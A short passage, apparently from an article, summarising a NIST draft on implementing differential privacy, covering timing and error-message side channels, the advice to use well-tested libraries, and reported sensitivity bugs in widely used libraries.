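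In the NIST draft, Near and colleagues also warn about timing, and about databases that were not built for private analysis. For example, a query might divide by zero only if a particular person is in the data, so the error message would reveal that person's presence. They advise using existing, well-tested libraries whenever possible instead of writing new code. That is sensible, although Casacuberta and colleagues found some of the wrong sensitivities in widely used libraries from Google and IBM. Near and colleagues describe the draft as guidance and a first step towards standards for certifying implementations.
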